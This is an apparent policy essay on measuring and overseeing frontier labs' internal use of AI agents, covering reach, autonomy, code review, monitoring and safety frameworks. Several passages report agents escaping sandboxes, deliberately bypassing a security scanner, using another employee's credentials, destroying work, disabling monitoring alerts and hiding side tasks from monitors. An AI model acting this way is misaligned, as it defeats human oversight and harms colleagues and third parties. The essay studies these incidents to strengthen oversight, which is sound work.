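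Assuming one failure may still be too few for a model that is very good at hacking. The July agents combined several previously unknown weaknesses, so the number of assumed failures should rise with the model's measured ability. OpenAI already adjusts its monitoring to a model's ability. Since August, for models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol, it has required monitoring of reasoning in all training and evaluation that uses tools. For its stronger Astra models, the requirement covers all work with tools.

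It is harder to tell whether two barriers are independent. Two barriers that depend on the same password or service can fail together, and in July many of OpenAI's research workloads shared a single credential for the package service. A developer that wants a lower score has an incentive to count such barriers as separate. The best check is to have people or models attack the barriers regularly, because several unrelated changes can combine over a few days or weeks to open gaps. A reach score should therefore include the date of the last such test and expire when the company adds a connection or moves a more capable model into the same environment.

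## How long does the model work without a person checking?

Two agents with the same reach can need very different supervision if they differ in autonomy. For example, one agent might stop after every change so that an engineer can read it, while another works overnight and hands over a finished program in the morning. Both get the same reach score, but the overnight agent can build hours of work on an early mistake before anyone sees it.

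Discussions of autonomy often mix up what a model is able to do alone, what the company permits it to do alone and what it does alone in practice. Only the last two describe access, because a model's ability is the same whoever has access to it. METR measures ability as a time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, close to the limit of what METR's tasks could measure. Those are hours of human work, so the figure doesn't show how long the model took or how long anyone left it alone.

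Anthropic infers from the use of Claude Code, its programming agent, that existing models could already work alone for longer than they do. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that in the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months. The rise was smooth across model releases, but if better models had been the only cause, one would expect jumps when they came out. The figures cover Claude Code's users in general and may not match how Anthropic's own staff work.

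Staff may also check the model's work more or less closely than company rules require. A company may allow overnight runs while its engineers check every hour, or it may require a review that everyone approves without reading. The conditions attached to a grade should be based on what the company permits, because practice can change within a week without anyone deciding to change it. Data on practice can then show whether staff follow the rules.

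### From assistant to independent worker

Stix and colleagues attach no measurements to their range of internal uses, from assistant to virtual colleague, but five measures fit along it roughly as follows:

| Measure | Assistant | Worker on part of a project | Independent worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run without human steering | Seconds to minutes | Minutes to hours | Hours to days |
| Changes a person reviews | All, because the person makes them | Most, before they take effect | A sample, or none |
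| Who sets the task | A person, step by step | A person sets a goal and the model plans the steps | The model chooses the problem |
| Actions that need approval | Every action | Those that are hard to undo | Few or none |
| Stopping a run | The user closes the window | The user has to notice a problem first | Someone has to find and halt many agents |

Few deployments fit a single column. For example, a model that chooses its own experiments but needs a person's approval to start each one is an independent worker by one measure and an assistant by another. Averaging the five measures would hide this difference, so a useful record lists each one separately.

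**Length of runs.** Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers say whether their models typically run without steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. A company can get this from its logs, but clock time doesn't reflect the number of agents working. An agent that runs for 20 minutes and starts 30 helpers for the same 20 minutes has used more than ten hours of agent time without a person checking.

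OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, agents ran for less total time than people worked. At the mid-August ratio, even researchers who did nothing but supervise could spend at most about 19 minutes on each hour of agent work. Some researchers have far more to supervise than others. The median researcher used over $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000.

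Recorded run length is also easy to shorten without any more checking. Typing "carry on" without looking at the work counts as ending an unsteered run. It would be better to count the changes that take effect between inspections.

OpenAI says it has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. Its next goal, due by March 2028, is an automated researcher, which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. Even if both systems ran for the same number of hours, a strange result would be easier to notice when a person chose the question, because that person has some idea of what the answer should look like.

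OpenAI says that, for now, people set its research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. As evidence, it sorted its agents' output by type of research work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. This is weak evidence because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of text that models produce. A decision to drop a project can take one sentence, while the code for its replacement may take thousands of lines.

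Anthropic's account of its models' abilities makes the claim more plausible. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Claude can run a well-specified experiment extremely fast but is still much worse at choosing which problems are worth solving. If that is why people still set the tasks, companies will have less reason to keep the practice as models improve, and any that want to keep it will need a rule requiring it.

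Charnock and colleagues' examples of uses a developer might prohibit include putting code into production autonomously, handling customer data unsupervised and letting a model modify its own weights. For less drastic actions, the strictest rule would require a person's approval every time, but people tire of giving it. Anthropic found that experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than new users do, but also interrupt it more often.

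Replacing approval of each action with supervision may be sensible. A person who watches an agent and steps in when something looks wrong can have more control than one who clicks "yes" two hundred times a day. But this works only while the person is watching, and OpenAI reports that a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once. Approval is best kept for actions that are hard to undo, because interrupting afterwards is too late.

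**How quickly a run can be stopped.** OpenAI's post gives no stopping times, but its account of July shows why they are hard to define. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down the service supplying isolated environments for training. The agents had begun returning to its network a week earlier, and for most of that week nobody knew. After the June alert, the failure was the decision to carry on. A stopping time should therefore be measured from when the model goes wrong, so that it includes the time people take to notice and decide.

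The record also has to state what stopped, because halting one model may leave the amount of unsupervised work almost unchanged. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted its Astra models to more secure research environments. Over the following week, computing for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training work OpenAI analysed, but growth in other models' share of the processors offset about 85% of the drop. OpenAI interprets this as researchers moving their work to other models.

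### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic tried to put a single number on how much of its research and development AI carries out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the number along with measures of oversight and of computing use. The R&D Automation Index, which the company calls a prototype, uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives the main levels:

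- AL0: AI plays no part in the work.
- AL1 and AL2: the steps between no involvement and collaboration.
- AL3: AI collaborates, and can do large portions of a task under close human direction.
- AL4: AI "leads". It can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
- AL5: AI works fully autonomously. It finds a problem, decides what to do, develops and tests a solution and deploys it with no person involved.

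Claude led less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August. More than 90% of the August work was at AL3 or above, and roughly two-thirds was at AL3. Anthropic found no work at AL5.

The company based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages and documents, and it notes that its own models did the rating. That could bias the result either way. A model might credit Claude with work that a person had planned in an unrecorded conversation, or miss Claude's part in work that an employee reported as their own. If the company used the same rating method in both months, the rise is more trustworthy than the level, since a constant bias would affect both figures. But the bias may not be constant, because agents write more of the records each month and a rater may find their contributions easier to see.

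A percentage of work also depends on how one divides the work into tasks. If Claude leads 99 small repairs and a person makes one decision about the design of the next model, Claude has led 99% of the tasks but arguably not most of the work. Agents that are cheap to run also take on jobs that nobody would have bothered with before, which raises Claude's share even if people do as much as they did in February.

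For grading access, the larger problem is that AL4 shows who did the work but gives little information about how closely anyone checked it. A task that Claude led can count as supervised whether the supervisor read every line or glanced at a summary. The index is a good indicator of where the company is heading, but a grade would also need the other measures.

Anthropic's oversight figures fill part of this gap. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that over 30,000 agents are doing research and engineering at any one time, and Mint specifies that the count covers the company's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor checks every action by these agents before it takes effect. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. Another system reviews work afterwards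 and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of these reach a person.

So people look at roughly one flagged transcript in 2,000, and models choose which one. This may be the only workable arrangement at such volume, but how well it works depends on how much the monitors miss. A low blocking rate could result from either well-behaved agents or a poor monitor, so attacking the monitors is a better test. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

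An outside assessment published in November doesn't resolve the uncertainty about the index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it, so full access would not have produced a clear figure either.

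### OpenAI's intervention figures

OpenAI's September post reports how often people had to step in. The company used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and sorted the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range involved at least one human intervention.

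The remaining successes, somewhat under half, are more interesting for grading because an agent did work that would take a person roughly half a day to a full day, with nobody redirecting it. The agent may have finished in much less time, and the researcher may have checked the result carefully at the end. An intervention count measures how much help the agent got along the way, not how much scrutiny its work received. For example, a person who corrects an agent's approach at the start and then accepts whatever comes back counts as having intervened.

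OpenAI's sample also leaves out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, and those are probably the ones where a person's judgement matters most. The figure covers several months in which agents were improving, so it may overstate how often people were still stepping in by July.

OpenAI's "over half" and Anthropic's 26% can't be compared to judge which company's agents are more independent. Anthropic's figure is a share of all its research and development work, while OpenAI's is a share of successful tasks of one length. A task with an intervention could also easily count as AL4, since that level assumes a supervisor. Both companies could publish a more comparable number, such as the share of agent-written changes to training code that took effect before a person had read them.

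### When people can't read everything

That number would come closest to measuring oversight directly. Charnock and colleagues propose a similar measure, the share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, along with the methods used. But this share can stay high even after the reviews stop being effective.

The cause is that agents write code faster than people can review it. By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May 2026. Human review of that code has become the bottleneck, according to the technology site The Decoder, which explains this with Amdahl's law, under which the parts of a process that stay slow limit how much faster the whole can get. If writing a program takes four days and reviewing it takes one, agents that cut the writing time to nothing make the whole job five times faster. Any further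 gain has to come from reviewing less or reviewing faster.

If a company produces 5,000 lines of code a day, ten reviewers who can each read 500 lines a day with care can check all of it. If agents then raise output to 50,000 lines a day and the company still requires a person to approve every change, the reviewers have a tenth as much time for each line, but the reported review rate is still 100%.

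If careful reviewers catch 60% of the serious flaws in the code they read and hurried reviewers catch 5%, then hurried review of all the code catches 5% of the flaws. Careful review of a random tenth catches 6%, and careful review of the riskiest tenth should catch many more. In this example, a company that reviews 10% of its code has better oversight than one that reviews all of it, so a grade that rewarded the higher percentage would encourage worse oversight.

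A high review rate is not evidence of effective oversight if reviewers lack the time or knowledge to find reasons to reject a change. Ordinary records can show signs of this, such as approvals within seconds of a large change, almost no rejections, or reviews dated after the change went live. These signs are not conclusive, because rejections can also fall when the agents' code improves. A firmer test is to plant known flaws in proposed changes and measure the share that reviewers catch. The planted flaws have to resemble the ones the company fears, and someone must remove them afterwards.

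Informal human checks may be shrinking along with formal review. OpenAI reports that attendance has fallen at the office hours some teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and that one team has stopped holding them. Posts to one of its main internal support channels have also declined. OpenAI presents this as a gain in efficiency, and it probably is one. But a colleague helping with a broken experiment sometimes notices that the experiment itself is a bad idea, and a researcher who asks an agent instead may lose that second opinion.

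### When the reviewer is another model

One response to a review bottleneck is to automate the review. HotHardware reports that Anthropic already runs an automated Claude reviewer on all proposed code changes. According to The Decoder, in a retrospective test that reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents.

Catching a third of those bugs is a real improvement, since they had all got past the checks the company had at the time. But it is a poor result for a reviewer working alone, because two-thirds would still have gone through. The test used bugs that had already caused trouble, so it can't show how well the reviewer would catch flaws that nobody has found yet, or flaws that a misaligned model had written to escape notice.

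A second reviewer helps most when it makes different mistakes from the first. If a person and a model each miss 30% of flaws independently, only 9% get past both, but if they miss the same flaws, 30% do. The risk of overlap is greatest when one version of Claude checks code that another version wrote, since both may have the same blind spots from training. Hundreds of agents at OpenAI cooperated in July, so a company also has to consider that an agent and its reviewer might cooperate.

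Developers also use models to monitor training. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI as saying that its research team used Codex, its coding agent, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases. If one version misses a flaw in the next, that flaw could weaken the next version's own monitoring.

To reduce the overlap, the company can use another developer's model as the reviewer, although that would mean giving a competitor's model access to the code. It can also have people reread a random sample of what the automated reviewer approved, and test the reviewer with the same planted flaws it gives human reviewers. If the reviewer passes, the company has a good reason to let agents work for longer between human checks. Its records should still count those runs as unchecked by a person, and list the automated review separately as a safeguard.

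## When does testing by staff become everyday use?

A trial and everyday use can look the same in a company's records of users, reach and autonomy. In both, 20 engineers might run the same agent on the same code for six hours a day. The two differ in why the engineers have the model and when they have to give it up. This matters because companies often run tests with weaker safeguards than they would accept in ordinary work, and because the EU's AI Act exempts some research and testing.

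### From scripted tests to the company default

A model can become an everyday tool in five steps, although a company may skip some or take several at once:

| Step | Who picks the tasks | What happens to the output | What the company loses if it withdraws the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted tests | Test designers, in advance | A program scores it | Test results |
| Open-ended probing | Testers, as they go along | Testers report anything worrying | Answers to open questions about the model |
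| Volunteers' own work | Volunteers, from their normal jobs | Volunteers keep what they find useful | Some convenience, since the older model still works |
| One team relies on it | The team's manager | It goes into a product or research project | The team's deadlines |
| Company default | Anyone with work to do | It goes into much of what the company makes | Work across the company, until staff switch to another model |

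In scripted tests and open-ended probing, people give the model tasks to learn about the model, whereas volunteers who bring their own work mainly want the work done. An engineer whose agent fixes a bug on the first attempt has little reason to report the success. Volunteers are also likely to choose tasks they expect to go well, so their experience is useful evidence but less systematic than a designed test.

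A team relies on the model once its plans depend on it, for instance when the team promises a date it could meet only with the model's help. The model becomes the company default when employees get it by opening their usual tool without choosing a model, and by then most of its users never decided to try it.

Dogfooding, short for "eating your own dog food", is the practice among software companies of having staff use an unreleased product. It begins with the volunteers and can continue through the later steps. With an email program, employees run into the bugs before customers do and usually lose only an afternoon of work.

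An agent can do more harm, and the harm can fall on people who never joined the trial. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes incidents from staff use of unreleased versions. One agent destroyed changes its user had made to some code. Another shut down all of its user's programs on a system because it thought one of them had broken. In a third case, the model used a login credential it knew belonged to a different employee. Volunteers can accept the risk to their own files, but they cannot accept risk on a colleague's behalf.

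### Signs that a test has become use

One sign that testing has become everyday use is that nobody has written down what the test should find out or when it will end. A test plan might have ten engineers use the model for two weeks to see whether it deletes failing tests more often than the previous model did. "Engineering has early access" is not a test plan, because it includes no question to answer and no end date.

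Another sign of everyday use is that the company keeps the model's output in its code, data or decisions. If an engineer adds code the model wrote to a product, or a researcher trains the next model on data the model generated, the effects remain after the company withdraws access. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) reports heavy use of Claude Mythos Preview inside the company for coding and generating data, while outsiders could use the model only through a limited research preview.

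A company can also ask which work would stop if it withdrew the model at short notice. If a product team could not deliver without it, the model is in everyday use. Asking about one model at a time can be misleading, though. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August 2026, researchers seem to have moved much of their work to other models. No single model was indispensable, but the researchers may still have needed agents.

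How a company chooses users also helps distinguish testing from everyday use. Test designers pick people whose use will reveal something, such as both beginners and experts, or engineers who work on very different systems. Giving the model to a whole team because the team has a lot of code to write suggests everyday use. Anthropic's staff widely used several versions of Opus 4.6 in Claude Code "largely for ordinary non-evaluation-oriented engineering applications". The system card calls this "internal testing", so a company's label doesn't settle whether the use is testing.

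These signs can conflict. A two-week trial on real work may have a written question and an end date but still produce code that the company keeps. A permanent red team that probes every new checkpoint has no end date, but it is still testing, because it has a question to answer each time and nobody builds on the answers. Kept output should probably count most, since it is the only sign that cancelling accounts can't reverse. A company could treat the two-week trial as a test and still review the resulting code as strictly as any other code that goes into its products.

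### Time limits and rolling checkpoints

An end date is easy to enforce because accounts can expire automatically and nobody has to judge whether a particular request was a test or ordinary work. An auditor can compare the date with the access log. An end date also prevents access from continuing just because everyone is too busy to object. Access ends unless somebody asks for more time and gives a reason, and the request leaves a record of the company's decision to continue.

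A time limit on staff testing doesn't prevent everyday use if it applies to each checkpoint separately and new checkpoints arrive before it runs out. Suppose a rule allows 14 days of staff testing per checkpoint, and a new checkpoint arrives every 10 days. After six months, staff have used 18 checkpoints, none for more than 10 days. The company has kept to its rule, but its engineers have had an unreleased model every working day. Anthropic gave staff several successive versions of Opus 4.6 late in training, which is the kind of arrangement such a rule would miss.

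It would help to track both how long a team has had any unreleased model and how long it has been since the last safety review. A new checkpoint would not reset the first count, but it would restart the second, because further training can change how a model behaves. The Mythos Preview case shows why the second count is necessary, since Anthropic's staff worked with the model when it was least reliable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that, by Anthropic's account, nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions, and that the final model was greatly improved.

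Duration alone is a poor measure of risk. Five people chatting with a model for three months may produce less output than a thousand agents do in a day, and one of the sandbox escapes described below took about an hour. A test can also be too short to find anything. *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, complains that outside testers get only days with a new model, whereas Anthropic's staff had used versions of Opus 4.6 throughout late training.

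### What developers disclose about use before release

The standard historical example is GPT-4, which OpenAI had internally for the six months before its release. The six-month figure doesn't separate safety testing from staff using the model for their ordinary work. Some later OpenAI disclosures are even vaguer. The GPT-5.5 system card mentions internal usage of "a pre-final version" in passing, and Pistillo infers from this that the model was in use inside the company before its release.

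Anthropic's cards contain more detail. For Opus 4.6, the company asked staff several times for reports of concerning or surprising behaviour and also collected feedback informally. This produced hundreds of observations. Anthropic judged the model more capable than its predecessor, Opus 4.5, and about as trustworthy. Because staff notice only some problems, it also had Opus 4.5 check about 10% of the new model's actions in Claude Code. The check found more incidents of the kinds staff had reported, but nothing worse.

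A 10% sample will probably catch common problems but miss rare ones. If it picks actions independently, it has a 90% chance of missing a harmful incident that consists of one action and a 59% chance of missing one that takes five. Anthropic's coverage has since improved, and by August a monitor was checking every agent action on its most-used internal platform.

#### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

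Until Mythos Preview, Anthropic let staff use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview was such a large jump in ability that the company added a 24-hour review to gain some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems. During the review, a small testing group had access to the model, but Anthropic kept it out of agentic tools such as Claude Code.

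Anthropic describes roughly a dozen quick assessments that its alignment, interpretability and security staff ran in parallel. (Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model as it works.) Some assessments checked whether the model deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities. In others, security specialists tried to get it to steal its own weights. One replayed a week of real staff requests to coding agents, while monitors examined the new model's responses.

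Replaying old requests is a useful stage between testing and everyday use. The model gets the variety of real work, but nobody depends on the results. However, staff wrote those requests for an older model. Engineers with a stronger agent will give it longer and harder jobs, which the replay won't include.

The review found no sign that the model was consistently pursuing goals of its own, and the model refused to help steal its weights even under pressure. The review also found that this version was better than its predecessor at completing side tasks without a monitor noticing. The team recommended going ahead, research leaders reviewed the recommendation, and the first early version became available for internal use on 24 February 2026. The finding about evading monitors deserved a lot of weight because the next stage depended on monitoring.

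Anthropic later concluded that the review had not tested long-running agent work hard enough. It gave three reasons. First, its automated testing tool can't easily simulate very long working sessions, and many of the worst behaviours are so rare that they would show up only across a large number of sessions. Second, a small group of testers can't create as many kinds of situations as a whole company does. Third, a 24-hour deadline leads testers to look for the most blatant failures. The company caught the most concerning behaviour only later, through monitored internal use. It still thought the review was worthwhile and plans to repeat it for future models.

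In the *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic explains that the model's reliability in testing and early use then led staff to use it "quite broadly", often with more access and less human involvement than earlier models had. By 7 April, six weeks after the review, the model was working on research, model training, security and the safeguards on Anthropic's products, sometimes with frequent human contact and sometimes without. Anthropic had not given the model permission to manage access controls, but acknowledged that it could not rely on restricted permissions to rule out any of the dangerous scenarios it had studied.

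The growth is understandable, but six good weeks are better evidence about common failures than about rare ones. Anthropic's monitors found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses. Clearly dishonest behaviour appeared in fewer than one in 500,000, and only in earlier versions. At similarly low rates, the model shared confidential information with colleagues by putting it on web pages that outsiders could have opened. Anthropic added new filters after finding this.

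#### Opus 4.7 and later models

Heavy use doesn't always produce good evidence. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, according to allthings.how, and wrote in the system card that it had first used versions of the model "substantially internally". It also had Mythos Preview review its alignment report on Opus 4.7, and Mythos Preview commented that the evidence from internal use was thinner than for earlier generations. A company has to set aside time to study how a model behaves, and with releases only weeks apart there may be little time.

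Anthropic has since reported on the subject regularly. Its system card of June 2026 has a section on "Internal deployment monitoring" under the heading "Reports from pilot use", which presents everyday internal deployment as a pilot for the public release. That fairly describes its value to customers, but a pilot normally ends, and staff can go on using a model long after its release.

### How OpenAI granted, withdrew and restored access

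OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) gives the most detailed public account of a company withdrawing and then restoring staff access to a model. OpenAI built the model to work on its own for very long periods. The post makes the order of the decisions clear, but it does not give the number of users or the length of the pause.

OpenAI began with limited internal use under monitoring. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that the model worked on extended, open-ended tasks, including the mathematics behind a result that OpenAI had announced in May. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. Judged by whether the output was kept, this was use rather than testing from an early stage, even though access was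 narrow.

Staff then saw behaviour that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one evaluation, it had to train a small language model in as few steps as possible and report the results only on Slack. The benchmark's public instructions were to submit results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its method publicly.

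OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cite it, including one by Anthropic's Opus 4.7, which another company was evaluating on the same benchmark. The leak seems to have done no harm and arguably helped the other participants. But it shows that a company can end access in minutes and still be unable to take back what the model has already sent out.

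In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model deliberately got round the scanner and said it was doing so, both to the user and in its written reasoning. Each step could have looked acceptable on its own. OpenAI concluded that checking individual actions was no longer enough for a model that may work for days, and it paused internal deployment.

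It made four changes before restoring access:

- It built new tests from the failures it had seen. Improvement on these tests went along with safer behaviour in later use.
- It trained the model to remember its instructions better, because its models tended to lose track of them during long tasks.
- It added a monitor that examines the whole course of a session, and can pause it and alert the user.
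- It gave users a better view of what the model had done and of when the monitor had stepped in.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards running. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated everything they missed as low in severity. One missed case was a command that would have shut down every program the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out. In another, the model connected to other computing environments allocated to the employee it was working for, and tried and failed to get into some that belonged to other employees, all without a good reason. OpenAI's severity ratings seem to depend partly on how these cases turned out.

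The replay is moderately good evidence. OpenAI built the safeguards in response to these failures, so it would have been alarming if the safeguards had not caught most of them. A rerun also can't reproduce the original situation exactly, and OpenAI notes that the model may not attempt the same action twice. The replay is therefore weak evidence of how the safeguards would handle a new kind of failure.

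OpenAI restored only limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards. That finding covered only staff use of this model. The next day, OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, which arose in a separate test. The company had also been adjusting the monitor to interrupt people less often, since the first version was deliberately cautious. Such adjustments also change the terms of access, though OpenAI describes them as routine tuning. Another weak point is that the user, who knows the task best but also wants it finished, decides whether a paused session continues.

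### A necessary test, or a risk nobody has assessed

OpenAI and Anthropic have both concluded from experience, with good reason, that no other test can replace limited internal use. Anthropic's main automated audit of Opus 4.6 used around 100,000 requests, and the company acknowledged that a test of that size is guaranteed to miss some very rare failures. If a behaviour occurs once in 500,000 responses, 100,000 ordinary responses have only about an 18% chance of including it, and it takes about 1.5 million to reach a 95% chance. Audits do somewhat better because they try to provoke bad behaviour, but they only target the kinds that somebody thought of.

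Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic's researchers found signs inside Mythos Preview that it was considering whether it was being tested, without saying so. Real work avoids this problem because there is no test to recognise. Evidence from real work is also becoming part of formal safety arguments. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that Apollo Research will assess, among other claims, whether OpenAI's models have not attempted to subvert the company's controls during internal use.

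The opposing view is that if the worst behaviour appears only in use, the companies discovered the risks by letting staff run a model with unknown faults on real company systems. Internal use also differs from public release in more than scale, because the model may reach much more of the company's systems. Small pilots of Mythos Preview with outside partners, who lack that access, turned up no serious alignment incidents.

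The case for limited use also depends on effective monitoring. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that, according to the state's attorney general, OpenAI disclosed in October that internally deployed agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI tried out, without proper oversight, models it knew to be dangerous. No court has yet tested that claim. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

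The evidence supports some internal use before release, but not the way that use usually grows. OpenAI found its model's problems while access was limited, so at least some serious failures appear before a whole company has the model. Limited access worked less well for Anthropic, because a small group could not supply enough variety of use. A company can add variety without giving the model much more reach, for example by recruiting volunteers from many departments and having a person approve each change before it takes effect. Requiring approval would slow the volunteers down and miss failures that appear only when an agent works for hours without interruption. Long unattended runs would need a separate trial, with few users and little access to live systems.

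Stopping quickly helps as well. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has since built a "Control Room" that can cut off model output to research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to stop. Someone still has to give the order, and this gets harder as more people rely on the model. OpenAI could pause its long-running model while few employees had it. Pausing a model that does most of a company's coding would disrupt far more work, which would give managers a reason to fix each failure while work continues. The best time to decide which findings will end access is therefore before the volunteers start. For example, a company could write down that ten engineers will keep the model for three weeks, but will lose it the first time it uses someone else's credentials or sends company data to an outside address.

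## Which stages do the developers' own rules recognise?

A company that decides in advance when staff will lose access to a model needs to record that decision, most obviously in its safety framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares these frameworks and lists commitments that many developers share, including a timetable for testing models, for example before deployment, during training and after deployment. When a model is tested therefore depends heavily on what the company counts as deployment, and on whether its rules set out any stages between the first internal user and the whole staff.

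### OpenAI's three stages

In its post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI divides its handling of a model into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model must pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, and the review covers the safeguards as well as the model. A detailed Japanese press account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes four overlapping kinds of protection. They are the model's own alignment, isolation from files and networks, automatic blocking of dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring backed by people who can step in. OpenAI relies on different ones at different stages:

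| Stage | How people use the model | Protections that carry the most weight |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, testing and use in isolated environments | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Staff use it for real work, outside isolation | Alignment, blocking and monitoring |
| External deployment | Outside people and organisations use it | Alignment, blocking and investigation afterwards |

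OpenAI distinguishes research from internal deployment by where the model runs. An employee who works with it inside an isolated environment is doing research. Once staff can use it for ordinary work in their own version of ChatGPT, the company has deployed it internally. OpenAI calls this a major change in risk because the model can then reach much more. These stages therefore grade reach, in the sense used earlier, which makes the line fairly easy to check. An auditor can look at which systems the model connects to without judging anyone's intentions.

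Before the model leaves isolation, OpenAI tests its alignment and how easy it is to monitor. A model is easier to monitor if it states any intention to cheat in its reasoning. Some tests look for particular failures, such as getting round security restrictions, while others replay records of employees' work with Codex to see how the new model tends to behave. The company also sets up the same filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons that it uses for the public. Staff who use Codex must generally run it with Auto-Review, a tool that judges whether actions look dangerous and sends doubtful ones back to the user. Monitors cover everything frontier models produce at this stage.

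These conditions are substantial, but the stages are in tension. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI isolates models during research because nobody can yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm. At the next stage it relies more on alignment, even though the model can reach far more. OpenAI can answer that the model has passed tests by then, and that the filters and monitors are still running. But the strength of that answer depends on the tests, and OpenAI's own research shows that models sometimes recognise when they are being tested.

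Isolation isn't fully dependable either. When a research model got past OpenAI's network isolation on 20 September, the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. OpenAI has since added blocks in two independent layers. Under its current rules, work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet.

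The first stage can also be larger than the word "research" suggests. One reason OpenAI gives for strict controls at this stage is that research may use larger set-ups than any public product. Its example is a group of 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in the mathematics of fluids. This was very heavy use, whether measured by computing, by autonomy or by whether the company kept the results. It still counts as research, which is reasonable as long as the isolation holds.

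Internal deployment, by contrast, is a single stage. It covers both an employee asking a chatbot to tidy up a memo and an agent rewriting training code. As 日本時事新聞 describes them, the stages have no limit on staff numbers or time, so growth from 50 users to the whole company would not by itself require another review. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, may examine decisions at each stage, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board supervises them. The company says it will stop training or hold back a release if the evidence falls short of its standard, which the press account doesn't include.

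### A framework that starts from ability

OpenAI's formal rules, set out in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), are older than the three stages and instead sort models by how far they have developed a few dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or hacking. A model at the High level needs safeguards before deployment. One at the Critical level also needs them during development, "irrespective of deployment plans". The framework counts some internal use as deployment, including significant agents that OpenAI uses only inside the company, if they substantially advance what AI can do.

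OpenAI requires safeguards for a model rated High when it deploys the model, but for one rated Critical it requires them before deployment, even if only five researchers in a sandbox will ever use it. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, OpenAI rated a model Critical for the first time. It had concluded that Astra, with suitable tools and access, could find new security flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without anyone directing it.

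A developer can't easily evade a threshold based on ability by calling everyday use a test, because the label doesn't change what the model can do. But such a threshold gives little guidance on how access should widen, because once a model crosses it, the same rule applies to five users as to 5,000.

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), Stein-Perlman welcomed the prominence the framework gave to misalignment during internal deployment, which the previous version had barely covered. He objected that the sections on safeguards generally don't state how sure OpenAI has to be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". A requirement for sufficient safeguards is hard to break if only the company decides what is sufficient.

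OpenAI now accepts that the framework needs replacing, though for its own reasons. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as an admission that the framework was out of date. The April 2025 version still seems to be the latest that OpenAI has published.

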